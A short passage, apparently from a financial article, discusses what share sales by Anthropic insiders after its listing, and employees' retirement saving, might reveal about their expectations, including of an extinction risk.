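The behaviour of other insiders is harder to interpret. When Amodei and his sister sold some of their shares after Anthropic's listing, they might have feared a fall in the price, wanted the money for something else, or not wanted so much of their wealth in one company. Restrictions in the prospectus also prevent some shareholders from selling. Up to 303 million more shares, almost a third of the number sold in the listing, could become available on 15 December 2026.

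Fear of extinction is no reason to swap shares for other investments, so an employee's pension saving would be better evidence of whether she expects it than her shareholding. If she expected everyone to die within ten years, she would have little reason to save for retirement, but if she saw a 10% chance of it, she should still save almost as much as her neighbours.
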